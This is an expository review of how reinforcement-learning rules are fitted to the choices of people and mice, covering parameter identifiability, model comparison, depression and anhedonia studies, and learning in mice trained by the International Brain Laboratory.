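# Inferring learning rules and changing goals from the choices of animals and people

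## What does it mean to fit a learning rule to choices?

Psychologists and neuroscientists often give an animal or a person the same small decision several hundred times and record each choice and its outcome. The choices change over time. For example, a mouse comes to lick more often at the spout that gives water, and a person playing two slot machines gradually favours the one that pays. To describe these changes, researchers borrow rules from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by reward. Each rule is an equation for how an outcome alters the next choice, with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting the rule means searching for the parameter values that make it best match one individual's record. The result is a learner model, a mathematical account of how that individual's choices change with experience.

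A fitted parameter can summarise how someone learns, so that a psychiatrist can compare patients with healthy volunteers. Researchers also use the model to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how much reward a person expected at a given moment, and neuroscientists then look for brain activity that rises and falls with them. Daw's (2011) tutorial chapter, *Trial-by-trial data analysis using computational models*, presents the whole toolkit as an application of general statistical techniques. Researchers also use these models for value inference, which means working out what an agent wants from what it does. This use is harder to defend than the others because of how the fitting works.

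### The task and the two equations

The standard experiment is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A participant repeatedly picks among options whose payoffs are uncertain, and learns about them only by trying them. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use a version with two machines and 1,000 choices. One machine pays on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the player doesn't know at first which is which.

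Experiments with people are usually much shorter. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, showed online volunteers pairs of pictures of everyday objects. In half of the blocks a choice won a dollar or nothing, and in the other half it lost a dollar or nothing. Each dollar was worth five cents of real bonus. The better picture in a pair gave the better outcome on 80% of plays (70% for some pairs), and the worse picture gave it on 20% (or 30%). Each participant made 160 choices but saw any one pair only 20 times, so there are only 20 choices from which to infer how that person learned about that pair.

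The most common learner model for such data has two parts. The first describes learning. The participant is supposed to carry a number for each option, Q, which stands for the reward expected from it, and after each play the number for the chosen option changes:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and r − Q is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the expectation. This is the delta rule, or the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after the psychologists who published it in 1972. If α is 1, the expectation becomes equal to the latest reward, while a small α makes it change slowly and average over many rewards. The weight of each past reward from an option shrinks every time that option is chosen again. With α = 0.3, the latest reward has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21,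 and the one before that 0.147.

The second part turns expectations into choices. With two options, A and B, the softmax rule gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q(A) − Q(B))))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a difference in expected value affects the choice. At β = 0, the participant chooses each option with equal probability, regardless of its value. At a very high β, the participant almost always chooses the option with the higher value. A rule like this, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is called a policy.

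Psychologists usually interpret the randomness in the softmax as error or exploration by the chooser. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences, that economists can instead assume people always take the option that is best for them. The choices then look random only because the observer sees part of what the chooser sees, so a low β reflects the observer's ignorance. Fitting the softmax to choices cannot show which interpretation is correct.

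### From a record to its parameters

A short record of choices shows how the equations apply to data. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 5, and both values start at 0. The participant is then equally likely to choose either option first, so P(A) = 0.5. The participant picks A and receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 1, so Q(A) rises to 0.3 and P(A) rises to 0.82. The participant chooses A again and gets no reward. The prediction error is −0.3, so Q(A) falls by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to 0.21, and P(A) falls to 0.74. The participant picks A a third time.

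The probability of the whole sequence A, A, A, given those outcomes and those parameters, is the product of the three probabilities, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.74 = 0.30. Statisticians call this number the likelihood. With α = 0.1 and the same β, the likelihood is 0.19, and with β = 0, which makes each choice a coin toss, it is 0.125. Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the α and β that make the recorded choices most probable.

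Three choices are far too few to estimate α and β. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, a very large β makes the second and third choices almost certain, which brings the likelihood close to its upper limit of 0.5. A search for the best fit would therefore keep increasing β without limit. If the third play of A also goes unrewarded and the participant switches to B on the fourth, the likelihood of the four choices is about 0.098 with α = 0.3 and β = 5. With the same α and β = 20 it is only about 0.025, because a participant with such a high β would have been very unlikely to leave A. One choice of the lower-valued option is enough to rule out the most extreme settings. A few hundred choices narrow the range much further, but not always to a single pair of values, because a higher α with a lower β can produce very similar choices.

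Researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because a product of a thousand numbers below 1 is too small for a computer to hold accurately. This sum, called the log-likelihood, is about −1.19 for the three-choice record. It would be zero if the model had given every recorded choice a probability of 1. An optimisation program then searches for the parameter values that give the highest log-likelihood. Such programs can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so Schaaf and colleagues started the search from 20 random points for each participant and model.

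At each step, the fitting program gives the model what the participant actually chose and received, and the model predicts only the next choice rather than generating a whole session by itself.

Maximum likelihood estimates each person's parameters from that person's choices alone, and with 160 choices or fewer the estimates can be far off. One remedy is maximum a posteriori estimation. The researcher states beforehand which parameter values are plausible, using a probability distribution called a prior, and then finds the values that are most probable given both the prior and the choices. Wilson and Collins note that this can improve on maximum likelihood when the prior is good and causes problems of its own when the prior is bad.

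Hierarchical Bayesian fitting estimates the prior from the participants' own data. The analyst assumes that each person's learning rate comes from a group distribution with an unknown mean and spread, and estimates the group and all of its members together. This gives a range of credible values for each parameter, whereas maximum likelihood gives a single number. Someone whose choices provide little information about α gets an estimate close to the group's mean, while someone whose choices are informative gets an estimate that mostly reflects their own data. Each person's estimate therefore depends partly on everyone else in the sample. This is usually acceptable for comparing groups, but less clearly so for studying a single unusual person, whose estimate the method will pull towards the group's mean.

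Before trusting these estimates, researchers can test the method on simulated choices, where they know the true parameters. In a parameter-recovery test, they choose values of α and β, simulate a participant who has them, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the fitted values with the originals. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the delta rule with softmax, simulating 1,000 choices between their two machines each time. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones. The estimates of β were good between about 1 and 10 and worse outside that range, and most of the bad estimates of α came from simulated participants whose β was also outside it. When β is near 0, choices hardly depend on the learned values, so they provide little information about how those values changed. When β is very high, raising it further barely changes behaviour, so its exact value is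 hard to estimate.

In another of their simulations, the artificial participants had a mild preference for the left-hand machine regardless of reward. A model without a term for that preference gave poor estimates of both α and β, and adding the term corrected them. Leaving a habit out of the model can therefore distort the estimates of the other parameters, even when the habit itself is of no interest.

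### Choosing between rules

The delta rule is only one candidate. A participant might follow win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure, without storing any values. Participants might also perseverate, meaning that they tend to repeat past choices whatever the outcome. People who grasp that one picture in a pair is good exactly when the other is bad might update both values after each play. Schaaf and colleagues built this possibility into several of their six models. Another candidate is a policy-gradient rule, which shifts the policy directly towards rewarded actions without storing values.

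Comparing the candidates on raw likelihood would favour the most complicated, because extra parameters nearly always let a model fit the data more closely, including its noise. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter for every choice, each set to whatever the person chose, which fits the data perfectly but can't predict any new choices.

The most direct protection is to fit the model to one part of the record and score its predictions on the rest, using the held-out log-likelihood. Values closer to zero are better. Random guessing between two options scores −0.69 per choice, so a model must score higher than that to be useful for predicting the participant's choices. Records of learning are hard to split because each choice depends on earlier ones. Holding out scattered single trials leaks information about them into the fit through neighbouring trials, so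 it is safer to hold out a whole block or session.

The alternative is to fit the model to everything and charge it for its parameters. The two usual scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where log L is the highest log-likelihood the model reaches, k is its number of parameters, T is the number of choices, and a lower score is better:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

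BIC = −2 log L + k log T

For a record of 160 choices, log T is about 5.1, so an extra parameter improves BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 2.5. To improve AIC, it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. The two criteria can therefore select different rules from the same data, and BIC tends to select the simpler one.

Researchers can again use simulation to check whether either picks the right model. In a model-recovery test, they generate choices from each candidate, fit all the candidates to every simulated record, and count how often the true source fits best. Wilson and Collins ran this test with five models, using BIC to compare them. When the simulated choices were noisy, the delta-rule model had the best BIC for only 54% of the records it had generated, and random responding had the best BIC for 34% of them. A model combining the delta rule with a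 tendency to repeat choices had the best BIC for 30% of its own records. When Wilson and Collins made the behaviour less noisy by raising every inverse temperature by 1, the two models' recovery rates rose to 94% and 72% respectively.

So a simple rule may fit best only because the behaviour is noisy. In the same simulations, if all five models were equally likely beforehand, a noisy record best fitted by random responding came from random responding only 54% of the time, whereas when the most complex model fitted best, it was the correct one 97% of the time. A complex rule that wins despite the BIC penalty therefore has strong evidence behind it, at least against the other four models.

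### What a good fit leaves open

Comparisons of this kind only rank the included models against each other, and Wilson and Collins point out that infinitely many others are left out. Another of their simulations shows that a model can also score well in absolute terms and still describe the wrong process.

One simulation compared two artificial learners on a task in which one of three pictures indicated which of three actions would be rewarded. The first learner ignored the pictures and kept one value for each action. The second kept a separate value for each action under each picture. Their parameters were set so that both improved at about the same pace, from one correct choice in three to about two in three. The model that uses the pictures was then fitted to both sets of choices, and it predicted the first learner's choices better than the second's. This happened because the first learner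 had a high inverse temperature, which made its choices regular, while the second learner's choices were noisy. The high likelihood therefore reflected how regular the choices were and was not evidence that the model had the right mechanism.

Running the picture-using model on its own exposed the error. With the parameters fitted to the blind learner, it produced a far better learning curve than the blind learner's. Running a fitted model from the first trial, so that it learns from its own choices, is a harder test than predicting each next choice from the participant's real history. Wilson and Collins also cite an example by Palminteri and colleagues, in which the good option periodically turned bad and the data came from a simulated learner that adapted. A model that ignored reward and tended to repeat earlier choices fitted better than one that responded to reward. Predicting a repeat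 works very well one step ahead if the learner rarely switches, but when the repeating model ran on its own, it could not follow the change in which option was good.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (2024) therefore uses comparison to rank the models and simulation to reject any model that fails to generate an effect participants show. A model that does well on both tests may still not describe the actual mechanism, because two different processes can generate the same curves in a given task. The remedy is a different experiment in which the rival rules lead to visibly different choices.

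### Two inverse problems

So far, the analyst has treated the reward as known. The equations code a coin as 1 and no coin as 0 for every participant, and the fit estimates how each participant learned. If some people care much less about coins than others do, the model has no separate parameter for this, so the difference has to show up in α or β.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes a decision rule and infers the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for the agent. The analyst usually supposes that the agent already acts to maximise its expected reward, and asks what reward would make its behaviour sensible. Later versions use the softmax to allow for noise. The largest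 published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers on familiar roads come reasonably close to maximising expected reward because they mostly know what each route will be like.

Even then, many reward functions can fit the same choices. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and in a bandit task adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choices unchanged. Rawat and Rust treat this as a basic difficulty for both economists and computer scientists, who need further assumptions to single out one reward function.

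A worse difficulty arises when a person is still learning, because the decision rule itself is then wrong. Suppose two people value a coin equally, and option A always pays a coin while option B never does. Both start with values of 0 and have β = 5, but one learns with α = 0.3 and the other with α = 0.05. After two plays of A, the fast learner's Q(A) is 0.51 and the slow learner's is about 0.10, so they choose A with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.62. An analyst who assumes that both already know what the options pay, and who works backwards through the softmax with the correct β, will conclude that a coin is worth 0.51 to the first person and 0.10 to the second. The first person will seem to want money about five times as much as the second, when the second has only been slower to learn which option pays.

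A longer record would correct this mistake, since the slow learner's value reaches 0.92 after 50 plays of A, but many records stop well before that. In an experiment with 20 choices per pair, a person with this learning rate who picked the better option every time, and won every time, would finish with a value of 0.64 for it. Values inferred from choices made during learning therefore mix what the person wants with what the person has discovered so far, and separating the two requires a model of the learner.

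Some computer scientists have tried to account for learning when they infer an agent's reward. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use the series of policies that an agent passes through as it improves. They assume that each update moves the policy along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, so the direction of each change gives information about the reward. Early mistakes, which the classical method would misinterpret, therefore become evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar approach for an agent that learns by REINFORCE, the best-known policy-gradient rule. The method requires the analyst to observe every state and action and to know the agent's learning rate in advance, and that rate must be small.

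An analyst can look up the learning rule and learning rate of a simulated agent, but has to estimate those of a mouse or a person from behaviour, often from the same choices used to infer the values. An error in the learning rule will then cause an error in the inferred reward.

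## Can a fit tell how fast someone learns from how much they value a reward?

The fits described so far code a coin as 1 for everybody. To allow for people who care more or less about coins, the analyst can give each person a reward sensitivity, ρ, a factor that scales how large an outcome is for whoever receives it. The delta rule becomes

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

and there are now three parameters to estimate: α, β and ρ. The choices, however, determine only two numbers, α and the product βρ.

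### One parameter with two names

Let q be the value that the same person would have learned from the same outcomes with ρ = 1, and let both Q and q start at zero. If Q = ρq before an outcome, then after it

Q(new) = ρq + α(ρr − ρq) = ρ(q + α(r − q)) = ρq(new)

so Q remains exactly ρ times q for the whole session. The softmax multiplies differences in Q by β, which means that the probability of each choice depends on βρ(q(A) − q(B)). A person with ρ = 2 and β = 2.5 makes every choice with the same probability as a person with ρ = 1 and β = 5. Caring more about money and choosing less randomly are therefore the same parameter, and a longer record will not help, because the two descriptions give every possible record the same likelihood. An analyst who reports that one person values money twice as much as another has assumed that both have the same β.

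Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) work through this algebra in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*. They conclude that a researcher who fixes ρ at 1 and finds that β correlates with some trait would have found the same correlation with ρ by fixing β instead. (They call the estimable quantity a ratio of the two, but the equations above give the product.) The learning rate α does not have this problem, because its value is the same whichever of the other two the researcher fixes.

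The identity depends on where the values start. If the analyst starts both options at 0.5, whatever a person's ρ, the fit will return separate estimates of β and ρ. It can separate them because the analyst has assumed that everyone begins by expecting the same half-unit of subjective value, which nobody has measured.

Using several kinds of outcome is a better remedy. If a task has wins and losses, each with its own sensitivity, and a single β governs all the choices, the fit returns β times each sensitivity. β cancels from the ratio of these two products, so the analyst learns how heavily the person weighs losses against wins, but not how much either matters in absolute terms. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (2023) fitted a model of this type, with separate learning rates and sensitivities for reward and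 punishment, to the choices of 369 people. Varying the size of a single kind of reward can similarly show whether £1 is worth ten times as much as 10p to someone, but not what 10p is worth.

The value of a reward can also be measured against effort, in a task that requires no learning. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025), people accepted or declined offers of reward for effort. Depressed patients with Parkinson's disease were less sensitive to reward than healthy controls (by 0.4, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.63), Parkinson's patients without depression, and people with depression alone. Their sensitivity to effort did not differ significantly. Noisier choices would have reduced both sensitivities, so this is some evidence that the depressed Parkinson's patients valued the reward less, assuming that effort is equally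 unpleasant for all the groups.

Researchers have also used data beyond the choices themselves. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021) notes that a participant may speed up because rewards matter more or because penalties matter less. The paper separates these explanations by combining response times with accuracy, assuming that people adjust their effort and caution to get the most reward for the least effort.

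Brain recordings can separate ρ from β only if the coefficient that links prediction errors to brain activity is the same for everyone. A simulation in *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* (2025) confirms that ρ scales the prediction error and β does not, so a stronger prediction-error signal might reflect a higher ρ. But it might also reflect a larger coefficient. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* (2021) shows that doubling ρ changes the predicted brain activity exactly as much as doubling the coefficient.

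### Fast learning or consistent choice

The learning rate, α, can be estimated in principle, but in short records it is easily confused with β. For example, two learners start with values of zero and choose option A every time. One has α = 0.1 and β = 10, and the other has α = 0.2 and β = 5. The table gives the probability that each will choose A again.

| What A has paid so far | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.2, β = 5 |
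|---|---|---|
| 1 reward | 73% | 73% |
| 2 rewards | 87% | 86% |
| 5 rewards | 98% | 97% |
| 5 rewards, then 5 failures | 92% | 75% |

After one reward, the difference in value is α, and the softmax multiplies it by β. The choice probabilities at that point depend only on the product αβ, which is 1 for both learners. Over the next few rewards, the value still grows by nearly α each time, so the two learners' choice probabilities stay close.

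The two learners' choices differ later because the value of an option eventually settles near its average payoff, whatever α is. After that, only β determines how consistently the learner chooses the better option. If the values have settled at 0.8 and 0.2, the learner with β = 10 picks the worse option about once in 400 choices, and the learner with β = 5 picks it about once in 21.

A change in the payoffs separates the two learners sooner, as the last row of the table shows. If the first learner is the real one, a single choice after the five failures gives on average about 17 times as much evidence against the second learner as a single choice after the five rewards. Tasks in which payoffs reverse or drift are therefore much better for estimating α than tasks with fixed payoffs. The task in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022) was deterministic,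 and the estimates of learning rate and temperature were so strongly correlated that the researchers set α to 0.06 for everyone instead of estimating it. They checked that their conclusions held for six other values between 0.01 and 0.20.

Because β and ρ are interchangeable, the same table applies to reward sensitivity. For the first few trials, a person who learns slowly but values the reward highly will look like one who learns quickly but values it less.

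### Anhedonia as low reward sensitivity

Computational psychiatry, which uses fitted models to describe mental illness, has relied heavily on this distinction. Anhedonia, the loss of pleasure or interest that is a core symptom of depression, could mean that rewards are worth less to a person (a low ρ) or that the person learns less from them (a low α). *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) tried to decide between the two by pooling 392 sessions from six experiments.

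All six experiments used the same task. A cartoon face appeared with a mouth that was either 11.5 or 13 mm long and visible for a tenth of a second, and the participant pressed one of two keys to report which it was. One experiment used mouths that were even harder to tell apart. Correct reports of one mouth were rewarded 75% of the time and correct reports of the other 30%. When people are unsure what they saw, they earn more by pressing the key that is rewarded more often, and most people develop a bias towards it. The evidence about α and ρ comes from how quickly this bias grows and where it levels off. The model had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1.

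Among the 255 participants with complete questionnaires, those who reported more anhedonia had a lower ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests), while α was unrelated to anhedonia. A change in ρ also explained the difference between patients with major depression and controls better than a change in α did. For a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, a change in α was the better explanation, although that experiment had only 24 volunteers.

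Several details in the paper weaken the result. The estimates of ρ and α were correlated at −0.41, at least partly because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Huys and colleagues simulated the full set of sessions 70 times and repeated a simpler version of the analysis on each simulated set. The median p-value for the link between anhedonia and ρ was 0.04, so even if the link is real, a set of this size would miss it almost half the time. The group comparisons showed only which parameter better explained a difference, and neither version had strong support over a model with no group difference. Huys and colleagues also state that β can substitute exactly for ρ, so the anhedonic participants may have valued the money as much as anyone but chosen less consistently.

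### Attempts to repeat the finding

Pulcu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity*, tested 40 currently depressed people, 39 who had recovered and 40 healthy volunteers on a different task. Participants made 80 choices between two shapes, and each choice could bring both a win and a loss, whose sizes drifted independently between nothing and £1. The currently depressed group was less sensitive to wins and to losses, but the learning rates did not differ (p = 0.71). This agrees with Huys and colleagues that the difference is in sensitivity rather than learning rate. It does not support their finding on anhedonia, since sensitivity was unrelated to the severity of symptoms within the depressed group. Both sensitivities were lower, as a drop in β alone would produce, and Pulcu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish reduced sensitivity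 from a lower β.

By contrast, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, found that depressed people with more anhedonia had lower learning rates and higher outcome sensitivity. The association disappeared when they included participants without depression. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) reports in its title that it found no deficit.

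Dillon, Belleau and colleagues (2024) made the most direct check in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression*. They gave the mouth task to unmedicated depressed adults and fitted the same model, estimating the parameters separately from the first and second halves of a session. In the first session, the consistency between halves was 0.46 for reward sensitivity and 0.33 for the learning rate, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.80 for the parameter that tracks how accurately people report the mouth. When they compared odd with even trials, the consistency of reward sensitivity and the learning rate fell to about zero, although this split disrupts a model that learns from one trial to the next.

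The same patients then entered a drug trial. The 11 who later improved on a placebo had started with a lower reward sensitivity (by 1.4 standard deviations) and a higher learning rate (by 1.8) than the 32 who did not. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in response bias, the behaviour that these parameters are supposed to explain. The trade-off between the parameters would by itself create differences in opposite directions, and neither difference appeared in the second session. Brown and colleagues also found one parameter higher and the other lower.

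Cheng, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults*, collected the largest sample for the mouth task, 726 people aged 13 to 31, and added response times to the model. In their version, learned values can bias a person towards one key before the face appears, or speed up the gathering of evidence for that key. Depressed participants showed less of the early bias than people with no psychiatric history (by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, p = 0.01), but their learning rates were no different.

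This is weak support for low reward sensitivity, because a lower ρ should weaken both effects of the learned values, and only one was significantly weaker. That difference would also not be significant after a strict correction for the nine measures that Cheng and colleagues compared. In their parameter-recovery test, the correlation between true and fitted parameters was only about 0.5 for the learning rate and for both effects of the learned values.

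Drug studies have not settled the matter either. Amisulpride blocks the dopamine receptors that pramipexole stimulates. In *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder* (2021), both drugs lowered the rate at which healthy volunteers learned from punishment. Amisulpride also raised their reinforcement sensitivity, so the two measures again changed in opposite directions. In *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* (2019), however, both drugs increased healthy volunteers' learning from punishment.

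Work from 2026 suggests that α and β may be too few parameters to describe what dopamine does. In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, volunteers on a placebo learned more from good outcomes and less from bad ones after exerting effort, but volunteers on the dopamine blocker sulpiride did not. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* found that patients off their medication earned far less than patients on it, and attributed the difference to more deliberate exploration rather than noisier choices. A model with only α and β could only represent both effects as changes in learning speed or randomness.

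### How far the contrasts depend on the model

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 articles covering 3,085 people, 1,242 of them patients. They analysed the articles in two ways and reached different conclusions. In a conventional meta-analysis of the published parameters, patients had a lower inverse temperature than controls, by 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.35), but no learning rate differed significantly.

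However, the articles had used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them. For the second analysis, Pike and Robinson therefore used each participant's published parameters to simulate their choices on five standard tasks, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. The difference in inverse temperature shrank to 0.003 standard deviations, and patients now learned faster from punishment, by 0.107 standard deviations.

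The printed 95% interval around that last figure, 0.107 to 0.108, is narrow because it reflects millions of simulated fits rather than the number of patients. Any error in the original parameters also carries over into the simulations, and Pike and Robinson report that their procedure recovered differences in sensitivity poorly. Which analysis is right matters for treatment. Low reward sensitivity would suggest therapies aimed at how much people enjoy good events, while fast learning from punishment would suggest teaching them to pause before changing course after a bad one.

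Much of the apparent disagreement about depression arises because papers estimate different parameters. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, asked 155 young people to learn which shapes led to pictures of puppies. They link anhedonia to a higher temperature, meaning more random choice. *Major Depression Impairs the Use of Reward Values for Decision-Making* (2018) describes depression as a failure to act on learned values. Huys and colleagues found a low ρ, and the conventional meta-analysis found a low β. In all four cases, learned values had less influence on choice. Together these results make a modest reduction in βρ plausible, but they do not show that depressed people get less out of a reward.

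The form of a model can matter even when two versions make identical predictions. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) found that models with a reinforcement sensitivity generally had better recovery than models with a temperature. In the simplest case, where each model has only one such parameter and values start at zero, the two models assign the same probability to every choice, so any advantage must come from the priors and limits that the analyst places on the parameters.

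A suitable task can nevertheless separate the learning rate from the product βρ. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) simulated learners with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and inverse temperatures from 1 to 36, and recovered all the parameters well except when choice was close to random. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) used 200 trials on four options whose chances of winning and losing drifted independently. Their estimates of learning rates and sensitivities were fairly consistent over two weeks. With a task like theirs, a researcher can reasonably ask whether patients learn more slowly than controls, or give losses more weight relative to wins than controls do. To ask whether money matters less to patients, the researcher still needs evidence that patients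 choose no more randomly than controls.

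## Which rules describe mice learning a task from scratch?

A mouse gets no instructions when it starts a task, so it has to discover that the pattern on a screen matters, that turning a wheel does something, and which turn goes with which pattern. Neuroscientists call this de novo learning, and it can take weeks. People starting a bandit task have much less to learn, because the instructions tell them that two pictures will appear and that one pays more often, which leaves only the payoffs to learn.

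Much of the evidence comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories that train mice on the same task with the same equipment. The mouse sits in front of a screen with its head held still and its front paws on a wheel. A striped patch, or grating, appears on the left or the right, and the mouse earns a drop of sugar water by turning the wheel to move the grating to the centre. If it turns the wheel the other way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait two seconds. Training starts with high-contrast gratings, which are easy to see, and adds fainter ones as the mouse improves.

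*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes 206 mice that started this training in seven laboratories. The 140 that mastered the basic task took 18 days on average, with a range of 3 to 59 days. Two details of the training affect what we can infer from the fitted models. After an error on an easy trial, the computer is more likely to present the same grating on the same side again, which discourages mice from always turning one way. The water reward also shrinks from 3 to 1.5 microlitres as the mouse progresses.

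### A policy with drifting weights

Most models of this task store no values and describe the policy directly, with a logistic curve:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + w₀)))

Here x is the contrast of the grating, positive if it is on the right and negative if it is on the left, so a half-contrast grating on the right has x = 0.5. The stimulus weight w sets how strongly the grating affects the mouse's choice, and the bias weight w₀ sets how much the mouse favours right turns regardless of the grating. An untrained mouse has a w near 0. With no bias, a mouse shown a half-contrast grating turns correctly on 62% of trials when w is 1 and on 88% when w is 4.

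Learning changes the weights, so the analyst has to estimate a path for each weight over thousands of trials. PsyTrack, a method from a group at Princeton, does this without assuming any learning rule, so it describes how the policy changed but doesn't explain why. It models each weight as taking a small random step after every trial, and finds the path that best explains the choices without large steps. A single choice gives very little information about the weights, so the estimate at any moment relies on many neighbouring trials. Typically, the stimulus weight rises slowly while the bias drifts between left and right.

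*Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2020) models each change in a weight as the sum of a learning part, which a rule computes from the last trial, and a random part. If the rule gives +0.02 and the weight rises by 0.03, the remaining 0.01 counts as noise. The noise therefore includes everything the chosen rule fails to predict, some of which may be another kind of learning.

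### What a baseline does after an error

The rule that Ashwood and colleagues tested most closely is REINFORCE. In this task it changes the stimulus weight by

Δw = α(r − b)·ε(1 − p)x

where r is 1 after a correct turn and 0 after an error, b is the baseline, p is the probability that the policy gave to the turn the mouse made, and ε is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left one. The bias weight follows the same equation with x set to 1. If r − b is positive, the update makes the mouse more likely to repeat the same turn when it next sees that grating, and the factor 1 − p makes the update larger when the turn was an unlikely one.

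Suppose a half-contrast grating appears on the right (x = 0.5), the mouse has a stimulus weight of 1 and no bias, and α is 0.1. The mouse wrongly turns left, a choice that had a probability of 0.38. With b = −0.3, the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.3 × (−1) × 0.62 × 0.5, or about −0.009, so the mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat the mistake. With b = +0.3, the weight rises by 0.009 and the mistake becomes less likely. With b = 0, the weight doesn't change after an error. The table also shows what would have happened after a right turn.

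| Change in stimulus weight | b = −0.3 | b = 0 | b = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct right turn (probability 0.62) | +0.025 | +0.019 | +0.013 |
| After a wrong left turn (probability 0.38) | −0.009 | 0 | +0.009 |
| Average over the two | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.012 |

The last row is the same in every column because averaging the updates over the mouse's possible choices cancels the baseline. A mouse with a negative baseline improves as fast on average as one with a positive baseline, but much less steadily, because the size and direction of each update depend more on which way it happened to turn.

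A negative baseline makes it harder to infer what an animal values. The equation uses r − b in place of the reward, so with b = −0.3, a correct turn counts as 1.3 and an error as 0.3. Read as preferences, these numbers would mean that the mouse finds a burst of noise and a two-second wait about a quarter as good as sugar water. Perseveration is a more plausible explanation, because a negative b adds the same push towards repetition after every choice, rewarded or not. The brain may have a mechanism for this. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal that trains actions without reference to their value.

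### From 30% to 92%

Ashwood and colleagues fitted these rules to each mouse's first 6,000 trials, for 13 mice from one of the laboratories. Plain REINFORCE, with one learning rate and no baseline, accounted for 30% of the trial-to-trial change in the weights. A version with a separate learning rate and baseline for each weight accounted for 92%.

These percentages measure direction. Each inferred change in the two weights can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, with the bias along one axis and the stimulus weight along the other. The rule also gives an arrow for each trial. The score is the share of the inferred arrow's squared length that lies along the line of the rule's arrow, averaged over trials. An arrow at 45 degrees to that line scores 50%, and one at about 16 degrees scores 92%. The score ignores whether the rule predicted the right size of change, and because the projection is squared,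 a change in exactly the opposite direction would score 100%. Random directions would average 50%. Simulated mice that learned by REINFORCE, with realistic noise added, scored 53%. So a score of 92% doesn't mean that the rule explains 92% of mouse learning.

Ashwood and colleagues warn that the split into learning and noise also depends on assuming the right rule. They simulated mice from four versions of the model and fitted all four versions to each simulated record. Every fit recovered the weights accurately, but the share assigned to learning varied greatly with the rule assumed. A fit with the wrong rule can still track the weights because the noise term makes up the difference. In real data, there is also the opposite risk that a rule appears to explain more than it does. The inferred weights follow the assumed rule unless the choices indicate otherwise, and a single choice provides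 little evidence. When the rule is flexible and the noise term is small, the weights will therefore match the rule partly because the rule was used to infer them.

Model comparison gives some protection, since AIC identified the version that had generated the data in the simulations. Among the real mice, the version with baselines had the best AIC for more animals than any other rule, although the preferred rule varied considerably from mouse to mouse. One of the other rules moved the policy towards the correct side after every trial, whatever the mouse had done. A mouse could learn this way if it understood from the noise burst that the other turn would have been rewarded. In the worked example, its stimulus weight would rise by 0.019 after the error.

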